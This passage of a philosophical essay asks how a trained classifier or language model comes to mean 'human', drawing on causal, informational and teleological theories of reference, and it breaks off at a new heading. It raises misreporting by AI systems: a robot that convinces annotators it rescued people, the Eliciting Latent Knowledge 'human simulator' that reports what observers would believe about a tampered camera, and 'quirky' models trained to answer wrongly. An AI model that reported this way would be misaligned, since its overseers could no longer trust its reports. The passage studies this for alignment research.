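Causal theories of reference start from the things that produced a set of examples, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about the rules that fit them. On these theories, a word or an internal state is about whatever stands in the right causal relation to it, even if nobody can write down a rule that picks that thing out. The designers' photographs showed humans, whatever rule the network learned from them. If that is enough to make the network's category about humans, it does not matter how many other rules would have fitted the photographs.

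### How a name reaches people who know little about its bearer

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known account of this kind in lectures in January 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. He argued against the view that descriptions fix what a name refers to. Many people could say only that Richard Feynman was some sort of physicist. That description also fits Murray Gell-Mann, yet when these people use Feynman's name, they refer to Feynman.

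Kripke suggests that a name refers through a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, other people pick up the name from them, and eventually it reaches someone who has never met him. When this speaker uses the name, he refers to the person the parents named, even if he has forgotten where he heard it or is wrong about where he did. If he learned "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator, but thinks he learned it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy, he still refers to the orator, because reference depends on how the name actually reached him, whatever he believes about that.

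Each speaker must also intend to use the name for the same thing as the person he got it from. Kripke imagines hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to his pet aardvark. A causal chain connects his use of the name to the emperor, but he is talking about the aardvark. Children who talk about Santa Claus probably do not refer to the saint from whom the name may derive. Because not every causal chain preserves reference, Kripke said he was offering a better picture of reference and not a theory of it, and he did not try to state exact conditions.

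He gave a similar account of words for kinds of thing. As Jylkkä (2008) explains in *Concepts and Reference*, people could introduce the word "gold" by pointing at some samples and declaring that gold is the substance found in all or almost all of them. Allowing for a few bad samples would help designers. If a network's category gets its reference in this way, it refers to the kind to which nearly all the figures labelled "human" belong, even if the labellers mistook a few mannequins for people.

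### Elms, water and androids

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) says he cannot tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still refers only to elms, because he relies on other speakers who can tell the difference. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. Among the people who wear, sell and test gold rings, only the testers need a way to recognise gold. So a speaker can refer to a kind without being able to recognise its members.

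Putnam's other example is Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers is XYZ, his abbreviation for a long chemical formula, rather than H2O. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell XYZ from water. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, an Earthling and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts and feelings when they said "water". Putnam argues that the Earthling still referred to H2O and his double to XYZ, because "water" refers to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around the speaker. It may take a great deal of science to find out what that liquid is. Both liquids would have passed any test available in 1750, so passing the test did not make something water.

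Suppose a company sells androids that only a blood test can distinguish from people. A shopkeeper who cannot tell his human customers from the androids still refers only to humans when he says "human", just as Putnam refers to elms. He would accept the result of a blood test. An image classifier that detects humans but cannot tell them from the androids does not rely on anyone in this way. It takes in an image and puts out a score, and cannot accept a correction from someone who knows better. A language model that learned the word "human" from people may have a better claim to share in their division of labour.

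In the Twin Earth example, a second planet is inhabited only by androids. Engineers there train a network on photographs of androids that match, pixel for pixel, the photographs of humans used to train a network on Earth. Both networks end up with the same weights and the same perfect test score. If Putnam's account applies to networks, the one on Earth has a category of humans and the other has a category of androids.

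Suppose an android then arrives on Earth and the local network classifies it as human. The designers want this to count as a mistake, and on Putnam's account it does. But it is easier to see why a person would be mistaken. The Earthling of 1750 who called XYZ "water" meant the same liquid as the one in his well, and learning that it was different would have given him a reason to retract what he said. The network has no such intention and only produces a score, so one could equally say that its category covers everything that looks human and that it classified the android correctly.

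Jylkkä explains the difference by arguing that a concept of a natural kind has two parts. One is a procedure for identifying members, such as a stored idea of what cats typically look like. The other is a belief that the members share some hidden nature, whatever it turns out to be. The procedure leads people to take a clever robot for a cat, or to miss a cat disguised as a skunk. These count as mistakes because of the belief about a hidden nature. In two experiments by Jylkkä and colleagues, ordinary speakers used words for natural kinds much as Putnam's account predicts. A classifier has the identification procedure, but nothing in its training requires it to have the belief.

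The philosopher Sarah Sawyer remarks in the New Statesman (2025) that "we're all externalists now," and the magazine credits the Twin Earth thought experiment with much of the shift to externalism. Some philosophers still dissent, and the agreement is mainly about the words and thoughts of people, who have intentions and a community to defer to. A detector has neither, so if causal relations give its states content, they must do so in some other way.

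### A detector that is right 99.9 per cent of the time

Some philosophers have tried to explain how a brain state could come to be about something before there is any language or intention that could explain it. They usually start from covariation, the idea that a state is about dogs if it occurs when dogs are present and not otherwise. Covariation is much closer to what a test set measures.

Fred Dretske worked out an early version in 1981, based on the idea of information. Papic (2025), in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, gives his definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

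P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver of the signal already knows. In other words, the signal makes certain something that was not certain without it. Fresh footprints in the snow carry the information that someone has walked there, given what the observer knows about snow.

For a human detector, r is the detector's firing, s is whatever is in front of the camera, and F is being human. Suppose the detector fires at 99.9 per cent of humans and stays silent for 99.9 per cent of other things. If half of the things that pass the camera are human, the probability that something is human given that the detector has fired is 0.999. If only one in a thousand is human, the probability falls to 0.5, because the 999 other things produce as many false alarms on average as the one human produces correct detections. Neither probability is 1, so although the detector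 is very accurate, its firing does not carry the information that a human is present.

If the required probability were lowered from 1 to, say, 0.99, the detector would meet the requirement in a place where half the passing objects are human and fail it where few are, so moving the camera would change what the detector means. A lower threshold also favours broader categories, because the probability that something is "human or mannequin" can never be less than the probability that it is human. If every false alarm comes from a mannequin, the probability of "human or mannequin" given a detection is exactly 1, and the detector meets Dretske's original definition for that category.

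A perfect score would not be enough either, because Dretske requires the connection to hold by law and not by coincidence. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of its own room, but not about that of a distant room that always happens to be equally warm, because it would not react if the distant room cooled down. The classifier that identified horses by a copyright watermark relied on a coincidental connection, and might still have scored 100 per cent on pictures from the same source.

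Dretske also saw that information in his sense is never false. If a signal occurs when s is not F, it does not carry the information that s is F. But thoughts can be false, and designers need to be able to say that a detector is wrong.

### Mannequins at dusk

A detector might fire at people in any light and at mannequins only at dusk. Its designers would regard the firings at mannequins as mistakes, but one could also say that the detector represents "human or mannequin at dusk" and is right every time. In 1984, Jerry Fodor gave the name "disjunction problem" to the difficulty of ruling out the second interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* surveys the main attempts to solve it and reports that philosophers have not agreed on any of them.

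Dennis Stampe, who helped to start this line of research in 1977, suggested that a state represents only what causes it under normal conditions. If daylight is normal, the detector represents humans, because only people make it fire in daylight. But we need a reason to count daylight as normal, and the owner of a night-time security camera might not agree that it is. Fodor added that even if the detector means "human" in daylight, we need a reason to think that it means the same at dusk. It could mean "human" in daylight and "human or mannequin" at dusk.

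Dretske's answer was to separate learning from use. During a learning period, a teacher makes sure the state responds only to the right things, and this fixes its content. Anything else that sets it off later is an error. Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which people stop learning. He also asked what would have happened if the wrong thing had turned up during learning. A mannequin at dusk would have set the detector off then too, so it seems just as true that the detector learned to respond to "human or mannequin at dusk".

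Dretske's answer works better for machines than for people. Engineers usually freeze a classifier's weights before they put it to use, so learning has a definite end. If a mannequin at dusk had set the detector off in training, the training procedure would have corrected the detector, provided someone had labelled the mannequin "not human". Where labellers mark mannequins as regions to ignore, the procedure would not have corrected it.

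The reply also relies on what the labellers intended, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes about teachers. Intentions already have meaning, so relying on them is a serious fault in a theory meant to explain where all meaning comes from. Designers can accept this because they are not trying to explain their own intentions, but they would still need to show that a state gets its content from the intentions behind its training. Theories that appeal to a state's function address that question.

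In 1999 Robert Rupert proposed a theory that allows for errors: a mental term for a natural kind refers to the kind whose members set it off at the highest rate. If 990 of the 1,000 people a camera has seen set off its detector, people have a rate of 99 per cent. Mannequins seen at dusk are not a candidate referent, partly because mannequins are not a natural kind. But if the camera has seen only one chimpanzee, and it was wearing a raincoat and set off the detector, chimpanzees have a rate of 100 per cent. Taken literally, the theory then implies that the detector refers to chimpanzees.

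### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he developed from 1987 on, is that some causes of a state are more basic than others. Foxes sometimes make people think "dog", but only because dogs do. If dogs did not make people think "dog", foxes would not either, whereas dogs would still do so if nobody ever mistook a fox for one. Applied to the detector, Fodor's conditions for representing humans are roughly these:

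1. It is a law that humans make the detector fire.
2. Anything else that makes it fire does so only because humans do, and humans do not depend on that other thing in the same way.
3. This dependence holds at the time in question, and is not just a fact about the past.

The third condition addresses the case of Pavlov's dogs. A bell made the dogs salivate only because food had done so earlier, but their salivation did not mean "food".

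The detector seems to pass at first. If engineers adjust its weights so that it no longer responds to people, it will also stop responding to mannequins, which set it off only because they resemble people. If the engineers instead add a heat sensor, it will stop responding to mannequins but still respond to people. Its response to mannequins therefore depends on its response to people, but not the reverse, so its firings at dusk count as mistakes.

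But the link between people and the detector can also be broken by changing the people. If everyone started wearing barrel-shaped costumes, people would no longer set off the detector, but mannequins in shop windows still would at dusk. So the mannequins' effect on the detector does not depend on the people's. Both effects depend on the human outline in the image, and on Fodor's conditions the detector seems to represent that outline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for a brain state that dogs cause through a single pattern on the retina. It adds that if there are many patterns, such as a front view, a side view and the sound of barking, each can still cause the state when the others no longer do. Then no cause is basic, and the theory assigns the state no meaning.

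Perfect androids are another difficulty. Anything that stopped humans from setting off the detector would also stop the androids, and vice versa, so neither depends on the other in the one-sided way Fodor needs. His conditions therefore do not make the detector about either. Kripke and Putnam could at least appeal to the history of the category to choose between the two, but Fodor's third condition concerns only the present.

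Critics have also asked why the causes of a brain state should depend on one another as Fodor says. A well-placed electrode might trigger someone's "dog" state whether or not dogs do, and an engineer could make the detector fire by writing a number into its memory. Saying that foxes trigger the thought because people take them for dogs already assumes that the thought is about dogs. By contrast, mannequins set off the detector because they share the visual features that training made it respond to. This explanation doesn't assume anything about what the detector represents, but it supports the view that the detector represents those features.

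### Person, light, pixels, label

The outline is one link in a longer causal chain. A person reflects light, the camera turns the light into an array of pixels, and the network turns the pixels into a score. All of these cause the detector to fire, and the distality problem is the problem of saying which one the detector represents. Papic points out that the chain also runs back past the object someone sees, to events such as the meeting of the perceiver's parents. Similarly, the factory that made a detector's camera is among the causes of its firing, though nobody thinks the detector is about the factory.

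Theories based on covariation face a problem because a detector covaries best with the nearest link in the causal chain, which is the image. A frozen network usually gives the same score for the same pixels, so when a person detector fires, the image was certainly of a type that sets it off. Its firing is slightly weaker evidence that a person was present. The more weight a theory gives to reliability, the stronger the case that the detector represents images rather than people.

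Training adds a label to the causal chain between humans and the network. An annotator looked at each photograph and typed "human" or "not human", and the training procedure adjusted the network to match these labels. Where annotators consistently make the same mistake, the network will tend to learn it. The network may therefore track what annotators would call human more closely than it tracks humans. A robot with this category in its goal could do well by rescuing people, or by making an annotator believe it had rescued them.

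June Ku, who has developed a formal theory of meaning and ethics for use in AI, thinks that the simplest systems with anything like beliefs and desires refer only to their own sensory states. External things cause the sensory states of every system with senses, so this alone does not make a system refer to them. A system comes to refer to external things by reasoning in certain ways. On Ku's view, we should credit it with thoughts about "the cause of this and that sensory state" when doing so explains its workings and behaviour better than crediting it with thoughts about the sensory states alone. The same test applies to its desires.

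On this view, the output of a bare human detector refers to its pixels. A rescue robot's output might refer to people if the robot moved its camera to get a better view, kept looking for someone hidden under a pile of coats, and stopped tracking a figure that turned out to be a poster. This account of the difference between the two machines is attractive, but it does not quite solve the distality problem, because light also causes the robot's images. To single out the person, the robot would need to reason about a cause that walks, breathes and is still present in the dark.

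Ku accepts that descriptions of this sort play a large part in fixing reference, and calls the position neo-descriptivist. This position can still accommodate Twin Earth. If a robot on each planet thinks about "whatever typically causes images like these", the description picks out humans on Earth and androids on Twin Earth, even though the robots reason in the same way.

Robert Cummins objected in 1997 to the idea that detection gives concepts their content. He argued that detecting cats by sight requires knowing what cats look like, which requires already having the concept of a cat. A trained network looks like a counterexample, since nobody gives it a concept before it learns to detect cats. Rupert made the related reply that the knowledge behind detection can be implicit. Papic answers that we then need to explain how the implicit knowledge comes to be about cats, which for a network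 is much the same as the original question.

### Human, mammal, adult, clothed body

Kripke's picture avoids the distality problem if people do the naming, because they can say that they mean the person and not the light. But it has a related problem at the moment of naming. Suppose someone points at a man in the street and says, "Let's call that a human." The man is also a mammal, an adult and a clothed body. What determines that the speaker named him as a human and not as a mammal? The philosopher Kim Sterelny called this the qua problem in 1983, from the Latin for "as".

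The humans in a training set also belong to many other categories, and having thousands of samples helps rule out many of these. Photographs of children rule out "adult", and a dog labelled "not human" rules out "mammal". But if everyone in the photographs is dressed, the samples do not rule out "clothed human". Street photographs also do not separate the biological meaning of "human" from the moral one, so the causal theory still faces the gap that Yudkowsky found between examples and concepts.

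Philosophers have proposed several ways to settle which kind a word names. Sterelny and Michael Devitt concluded that the person who introduces a word must also have some description in mind, such as "that kind of animal". They recognised that the words in the description then need a reference of their own. Penelope Maddy suggested in 1984 that the namer's brain responds to one natural kind, and that the word names that kind. Papic replies that if a word always named the most natural kind the brain could detect, it would be hard to see how people could name anything less natural. This objection matters for "human" if an AI's designers care about a moral category rather than a biological one.

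Max Deutsch argued in 2023 that the problem does not arise, because causes have their effects through some of their properties and not others. When hot acid breaks a glass beaker, its heat causes the break and its acidity is irrelevant. Similarly, someone might introduce the word "elephant" because the animal in front of them is an elephant. Papic objects that several properties are always relevant to an act of naming. Even if Deutsch is right, the natural candidate for the relevant property in a network trained on photographs is the figure's appearance, rather than its being human, because its appearance most directly led the annotator to type "human" and most directly makes the detector fire.

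Designers can settle what they meant by "human" by specifying, for example, that the word covers emulated brains or people without clothes. This fixes the reference of their own word, but it fixes the reference of the network's category only if the category takes its meaning from that word.

### Picking out a user by causal history

An AI could also use causal history directly to identify the people it should help. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has proposed such a scheme, called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). A precursor of an AI is an agent that could have behaved in a way that would have kept the AI's program from ever running. The AI's programmers are precursors, and so are the programmers' parents.

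The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe it is in. Within each one, it finds its precursors, decides which of them are human, works out what they value and acts on some combination of their values. To find them, it needs to know which programs the universe is running, where "programs" includes the workings of a human mind. Kosoy and Appel provide the mathematics for this step in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Their bridge transform takes a hypothesis about physical states and computations and determines, roughly, which computations the universe carries out.

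The AI also discards any hypothesis in which one of its precursors is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. This guards against the idea that it might be living in a simulation. If the AI came to believe that someone had built a simulated world to manipulate it, the builder would be among its precursors, so the AI would discard the hypothesis.

PreDCA handles some cases that defeat a detector. An android built after the AI is running could not have prevented the AI from existing, so it is not a precursor, however closely it resembles a person. The scheme also addresses the failure Hibbard conceded in 2012, in which an AI alters people to make them easier to satisfy. Kosoy says that only the people as they were before the alteration would count as precursors, so the AI would keep following their original values.

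Kosoy later added a way to single out the AI's user from its other precursors, the people who could have prevented the AI. The AI's actions eventually affect everyone, and everyone's actions may eventually affect what the AI observes, but for the user both happen very quickly. The user is roughly the precursor for whom the two effects together take the least time.

Even with causal history, the AI still has to sort its human precursors from the others. Kosoy suggests doing this with measures of intelligence and computing power, together with a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience. This is again a classifier, though not one that goes by appearance. She listed the difficulty of building a good enough one among her main concerns, and wrote that she had no concrete plan for it. Picking out the user by the round trip would make classification easier, but probably not unnecessary.

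The definition of a precursor also needs more work. In Kosoy's mathematics, it makes sense to suppose that H had acted differently only if the hypothesis leaves open what H did. If the hypothesis includes the claim that H built the AI, the supposition contradicts it. She proposes that the AI should then also consider vaguer versions of the hypothesis. The definition also raises a moral problem, because children born after the AI starts running are not precursors, so the AI would take account of their interests only as far as its precursors care about them.

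### Correct reference and correct behaviour

Under any of these theories, designers cannot infer from a test score alone that a classifier's category is about humans. If Kripke and Putnam are right, the category's reference depends on where the samples came from and what the person who introduced the category intended, so a mediocre classifier's category could have the same reference as a perfect one's. If covariation gives the category its content, accuracy matters, but the classifier detects images more accurately than it detects people.

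The designers might still get the reference they want, since nearly all their samples were humans and they know what they meant by the label. But these facts lie outside the network and don't affect how it runs after training. Suppose the two networks with identical weights, one trained on Earth and one on the planet of androids, each control a rescue robot. Both robots will carry the same figures out of a burning shop, even if one robot's goal refers to humans and the other's to androids.

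A robot built to find humans, and not just to act on its detector's score, would treat the score as evidence that could be wrong, as someone in 1750 could have treated the look and taste of water. If it learned that androids were on sale, it would look for another way to tell them from people, or ask someone who could test their blood.

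## The view that training and design fix what a state means

Teleosemantics holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because animals have hearts as a result of what pumping did for their ancestors. A heart that stops pumping has failed at its function, and a state can be false in the same way. A detector that fires at both humans and mannequins may therefore be performing its function badly when it fires at a mannequin, and its firing need not mean "human or mannequin".

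Fred Dretske's 1981 theory did not allow for false signals. In 1986 he turned to a theory based on functions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, he came to hold that a state represents humans if some process recruited it because it indicated humans, and gave it a role in causing movement. The state can be wrong after recruitment, but Dretske kept his strict notion of indication, which, taken literally, disqualifies a detector that gave a single false alarm in training.

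Dretske also worried about certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that steer them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive, and anyone with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water that kills them. The magnets seem to be wrong about where oxygen is low, but they could also be described as correctly indicating magnetic direction, if that is their function. Dretske answered that only a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect something represents the thing itself and not merely signs of it. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, when the list of signs is complete. The same applies to a network once engineers freeze its weights, because it then stops learning new signs.

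### What the user of a signal needs

Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 theory did much to interest philosophers in this approach, explains a signal's meaning by looking at whatever uses the signal. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates her view with honeybees. A bee that has found nectar dances, and other bees fly in the direction and for the distance that match the dance. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send them 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, such flights fed the hive when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance means that there is nectar there. Sperm are for fertilising eggs, even though hardly any of them do so. Similarly, the dance could often be wrong and keep its meaning, provided it was right often enough to explain why bees follow it.

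If the user matters this much, two copies of one network can mean different things. Suppose one copy guides a rescue robot, while the other searches a clothing shop's photographs for clothes shown on a body. The robot succeeds only when a person is there, but a mannequin serves the shop just as well. If each owner kept the network because it did its job well, then on Millikan's view the robot's copy represents humans and the shop's copy represents something like "figure wearing clothes".

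Users are easy to find in a beehive, but Shea sees no separate part of the brain that takes in all the representations and produces behaviour. Users are similarly hard to find in large networks. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) recommend mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's parts produce its outputs, as a way to find out which parts use which others. Shea's own theory does not need a separate user, because it relies on the relations between internal states and the world that explain how the whole system performs its tasks.

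### Flies or small dark things

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. This is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a moving pellet. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle whether the frog's visual state means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". If all the small dark moving things around its pond were flies, then snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things were equally useful.

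Defenders of teleosemantics reply that selection depends on causes. Flies kept frogs alive by being nutritious, and their colour provided no nourishment. This answers Fodor's version of the objection but leaves another unanswered. Frogs caught nutritious things by responding to small, dark things, so both the nutrition and the appearance help to explain why frogs have this visual system. Millikan emphasises the food because the frog's prey-catching system needs it, and concludes that the state means "frog food".

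The philosopher Karen Neander emphasises what the visual system responds to. A system cannot have evolved to respond to nutrition if it was never sensitive to nutrition, so on her view the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made no visual mistake, although a brain-damaged frog that snaps at the experimenter's hand has. Neander answers the distality problem by arguing that the frog responds to light as a means of responding to the thing that reflects it, and not the other way round, so its state is about the thing.

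Millikan and Neander would disagree about whether a person detector is mistaken when it responds to a mannequin. Training made the detector sensitive to outlines, skin and clothes, but not to whether anyone was alive. By Neander's reasoning, it represents something that looks human and is right about the mannequin, while by Millikan's, a rescue robot's detector represents people and is wrong. Neander offers her theory only for simple sensory states, so a more sophisticated system could still have a concept of humans that builds on such states, though it is unclear how.

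Shea rules out "small dark thing" as what the frog represents, because being small and dark does not explain how catching flies helped frogs survive. He leaves open whether the frog represents flies as a biological group or flying nutritious objects in general, and thinks explaining the frog's behaviour requires no more precision. Designers need a more precise meaning for "human", at least if their AI will ever deal with embryos or emulated brains. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, which looks for a better solution to the frog problem, reports a consensus that none of the many earlier replies is convincing.

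### Functions without evolution

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that an accident in a swamp produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no history of selection or design, so if meaning depends on such a history, he has no thoughts about anything. Many people find this conclusion hard to believe.

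Dretske tried to weaken the intuition with a second accident, in which a storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old car. The replica is identical except that the needle of its fuel gauge does not move with the fuel. Nobody made this gauge to measure anything, so it is not broken. Others compare Swampman's thoughts to Putnam's XYZ, which only seems to be water. These replies are less persuasive for anyone who thinks that Swampman would be conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and that already looks like a state with content.

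AI systems did not evolve either, so a theory that allowed only evolved functions would give their states no content. Shea's theory also allows functions that a system acquires during its own existence. He describes a simple device that drives along a track and stops at a charging point. If an accident had assembled the device, and a second accident then made it stop somewhere else, stopping at the new place would not be a failure. But once the device has recharged at the first point, its visits there help to explain why it is still running, and from then on it fails if it misses the charger. Learning can also give a behaviour a function. If a child learns to clap because it makes a parent smile, the clapping has the function of making the parent smile, whatever the child's ancestors did.

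Shea calls an outcome a system's task function if it meets two conditions. The system must produce the outcome across a range of inputs and circumstances. Natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival must also have stabilised it, or someone must have designed the system to produce it. On this view, a swamp creature starts with no meaningful states and acquires them as it interacts with the world. The theory covers the unconscious states that guide perception and movement, not beliefs, so it fits a detector fairly well. Landau and Keren think it also shows that lacking an evolutionary past need not stop a language model's states from representing things.

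### What the labels reward

A trained detector's function could come from its design or from its training. Engineers built it to detect humans, but the training procedure adjusted it to agree with labels.

Suppose that each of 10,000 training photographs shows one figure. In 200 of them the figure is a person in a full-body mascot costume, and hurried labellers mark all of these "not human". The other labels are correct. A network that recognised every human would match 98 per cent of the labels, while one that ignored people in costumes could match all of them, so training favours the second network. Later, this network is shown someone dressed as a bear and does not report a human. That output is correct if the network's function is to agree with the labellers, in which case it represents something like "figure that a labeller would call human". It is a mistake if the network's function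 is the one the engineers had in mind, which was to detect humans.

Shea accepts that functions from different sources can conflict. Someone could use a glow worm as a switch that turns on the heating at dusk, and its light would then have a function unrelated to the worm's survival. His account of content does not determine whether the detector represents humans or labellers' verdicts, because the account explains content by reference to a task. If the task is to agree with labels, the detector's correlation with the verdicts best explains its success, but if the task is to find humans, its correlation with humans does.

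The engineers might argue that their purpose takes priority because training is only their tool. Millikan's work suggests how they could make this argument. Babies have a mechanism that learns faces, which presumably evolved to help them recognise particular people. When a baby learns its father's face, what it has learned has the function of tracking him, although he played no part in the mechanism's evolution. Similarly, a detector could inherit its function from the purpose of the training.

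Shea objects that this works only when the learning mechanism has a fairly specific function. Someone who comes to recognize a loon's song through general-purpose learning might be tracking loons, one particular loon, or a pattern of sound. Gradient descent is about as general as learning can be, since it reduces whatever error engineers choose to measure. If the detector has a more specific function than that, the function comes from the engineers' reasons for choosing those photographs and labels. The case for the engineers' purpose therefore rests on their intentions, and the training procedure adds little support.

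### A diamond and a camera

Anyone who looked again at the mascot photographs would notice the labellers' mistake, but in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider mistakes that no human could notice.

In their example, an AI runs a vault that protects a diamond. The AI's predictor takes the camera's view and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries it out. People judge whether the predicted video looks good. But some plans are too complicated for them to follow, and a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, could produce a perfect video. To predict that video, the predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows in such cases.

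The obvious approach is to add a reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Engineers train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. This training could produce two very different reporters. A direct translator puts the predictor's results into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A human simulator instead reports what a person who saw the video would believe.

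As long as people answer the training questions correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people make mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it makes the same mistakes, like the network that ignored mascots.

When the camera shows a fake diamond, the simulator will answer that the diamond is there. This answer is a false statement about the diamond if the designers' purpose fixes its meaning, but it may be a true statement about what an observer would believe if training does. Either way, the owner of the diamond needs a way to get the other reporter.

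The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that uses pairs of imagined worlds. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to show exactly the same pictures. A pure simulator has to give the same answer in both, so engineers could select against it by rewarding reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter's answers could also differ because of a hidden fact unrelated to the diamond.

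### Proofs and experiments since then

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that uses only feedback on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. They illustrate the problem with an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers also want its best guess about whether the sun was shining. They can reward it for being right about the rain, but they cannot check its answers about the sun because nobody measured sunshine. An AI that gives its own best guess may therefore earn the same rewards as one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would accept.

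The theorem rules out only a guarantee, which is a weaker result than its title suggests. A network's inductive bias might still make the honest agent the more likely result, just as it might favour one of the rules that fit a set of labelled images. The theorem also does not cover methods that look inside the network.

*MechELK* (2026) uses a method of that kind to try to recover what a language model knows from its internal activity. One of its test sets combines 1,200 factual questions with "quirky" models, which researchers have trained to answer wrongly while still knowing the right answers. This is a sensible place to start because the researchers can check what the method recovers, which they could not do in the vault.

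*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) targets the model's behaviour instead. It trains a model under several levels of oversight, from worse to better, so that its answers depend on the level. Once the model is in use, developers ask it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. Since no ideal evaluator took part in the training, this works only if the model extrapolates from the imperfect ones as its developers hope.

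The evidence is more encouraging on how well models' statements match the rest of their behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about a case from a large number of its responses, then tests how much of that belief a single stated probability captures. For the best models, the stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the full inference, while weak models' stated probabilities were much less informative. A model that acted on its knowledge of tampering but reported what an observer would believe ought to do badly on a test like this, though one that relied on the observer's beliefs in everything it did would pass.

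### Meaning what the designers intended

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (Wheeler 2025) argues that design settles what a chatbot's sentences mean, much as it might settle what a detector's firing means. Wheeler's thermostat has no intentions, but when it displays a temperature of 70.3 degrees Fahrenheit, the display is true or false because the thermostat's makers designed it to display truths. Wheeler also shares the name Samuel and an email account with his son. When their bank sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them in particular, even though nobody at the bank had either in mind.

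ChatGPT's makers designed it to give true and relevant answers. Wheeler thinks this is enough to give its sentences meaning, though he denies that its training connects it to the chains of speakers that Kripke described. An accidental duplicate of the model, with no designers and no training on human writing, would not state any truths.

This view explains why a chatbot's wrong answer is false, and not just a string of words that someone might misinterpret. But while the makers of a thermostat want one thing from its display, a company may want its chatbot both to be truthful and to keep subscribers. If its developers train the chatbot on people's ratings, they reward answers that the raters believe, which is the same problem as with the mascot photographs.

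Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, thinks that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately, whether or not a mind does the optimising. A map and a city carry the same amount of information about each other, but the map is about the city because the mapmaker adjusts the map to fit the city. He also distinguishes what a remark means from what a listener can infer from it. If someone says "your hair is a mess" simply because it is, the remark means only that, even if the listener concludes that the speaker dislikes them.

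Demski connects this with ELK by asking how AI systems could join a linguistic community, whose members hold one another to accurate use of words. If an AI chose its words purely for their effect on people, it would not be optimising them for accuracy, so its words would have no meaning in this sense. Demski does not think goal-directed agents have to talk this way, since they can also cooperate to keep their statements accurate. One reader objected that we might have to examine the mind that optimised a symbol, and then whatever shaped that mind, to find out what the symbol means. Evolution can end this regress because it involves no mind. For a detector, however, there are already two optimisers at the first step, the training procedure and the engineers who ran it, and Demski's definition gives no way to choose between them.

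### Wrong about mannequins

If the engineers' intentions fix the content, a detector that fires at mannequins means "human" and is wrong about them. The same would be true of a detector that fired mostly at lamp posts, if its makers meant it to find people. Shea adds a modest requirement that even a designed system be able to produce the intended outcome in a range of circumstances, but a detector could meet it in daylight and still fail at dusk. Designers can therefore easily give a robot a goal that refers to humans, but the robot may still carry mannequins out of the fire because its detector mistakes them for people.

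Reference is more useful to a learner that can change how it recognises things. Millikan (1998), in *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, points out that a child may greatly change how she identifies cats, and which animals she calls cats, while her word still refers to the same kind. Whether a doubtful animal is a cat usually depends on facts about the animal, so the child can find out that she was wrong. A frozen detector, whatever its function, cannot change how it recognises people.

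Paul Pietroski invented an animal whose states have one meaning on Millikan's theory while its behaviour suggests another. The kimu enjoys seeing red, so every morning it climbs the nearest hill to look at the sunrise. This keeps it away from the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Kimus have this habit because it saved their ancestors from snorfs, and Millikan accepts that the state sending them uphill represents fewer snorfs in that direction. But kimus would also eagerly approach a red flag planted among a crowd of snorfs, which suggests that the state represents something red.

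## Whether language models inherit reference from human speakers

Designers no longer need a detector to mention humans in an AI's goal. They can give a language model the instruction "bring every human out of the building", or set out the AI's values in a long document. The word "human" in the instruction refers to whatever the designers meant by it, because they wrote it. It is less clear what the word refers to when the model uses it. A rescue robot that runs on a language model might write "no humans left on the second floor" in its plan and move on to the third. If "human" refers to humans in that plan, the sentence is false whenever someone is still lying on the second floor, and the word did not need a detector to get its reference.

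Baggio and Murphy's *On the referential capacity of language models* explains why it matters whether a model's words refer. Suppose a model writes that the mathematician Giuseppe Peano taught in Bologna. If the name, as the model uses it, refers to nobody, the sentence is false only under a reader's interpretation, and readers who interpret it differently share no standard for calling the model wrong.

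### The octopus and the coconut

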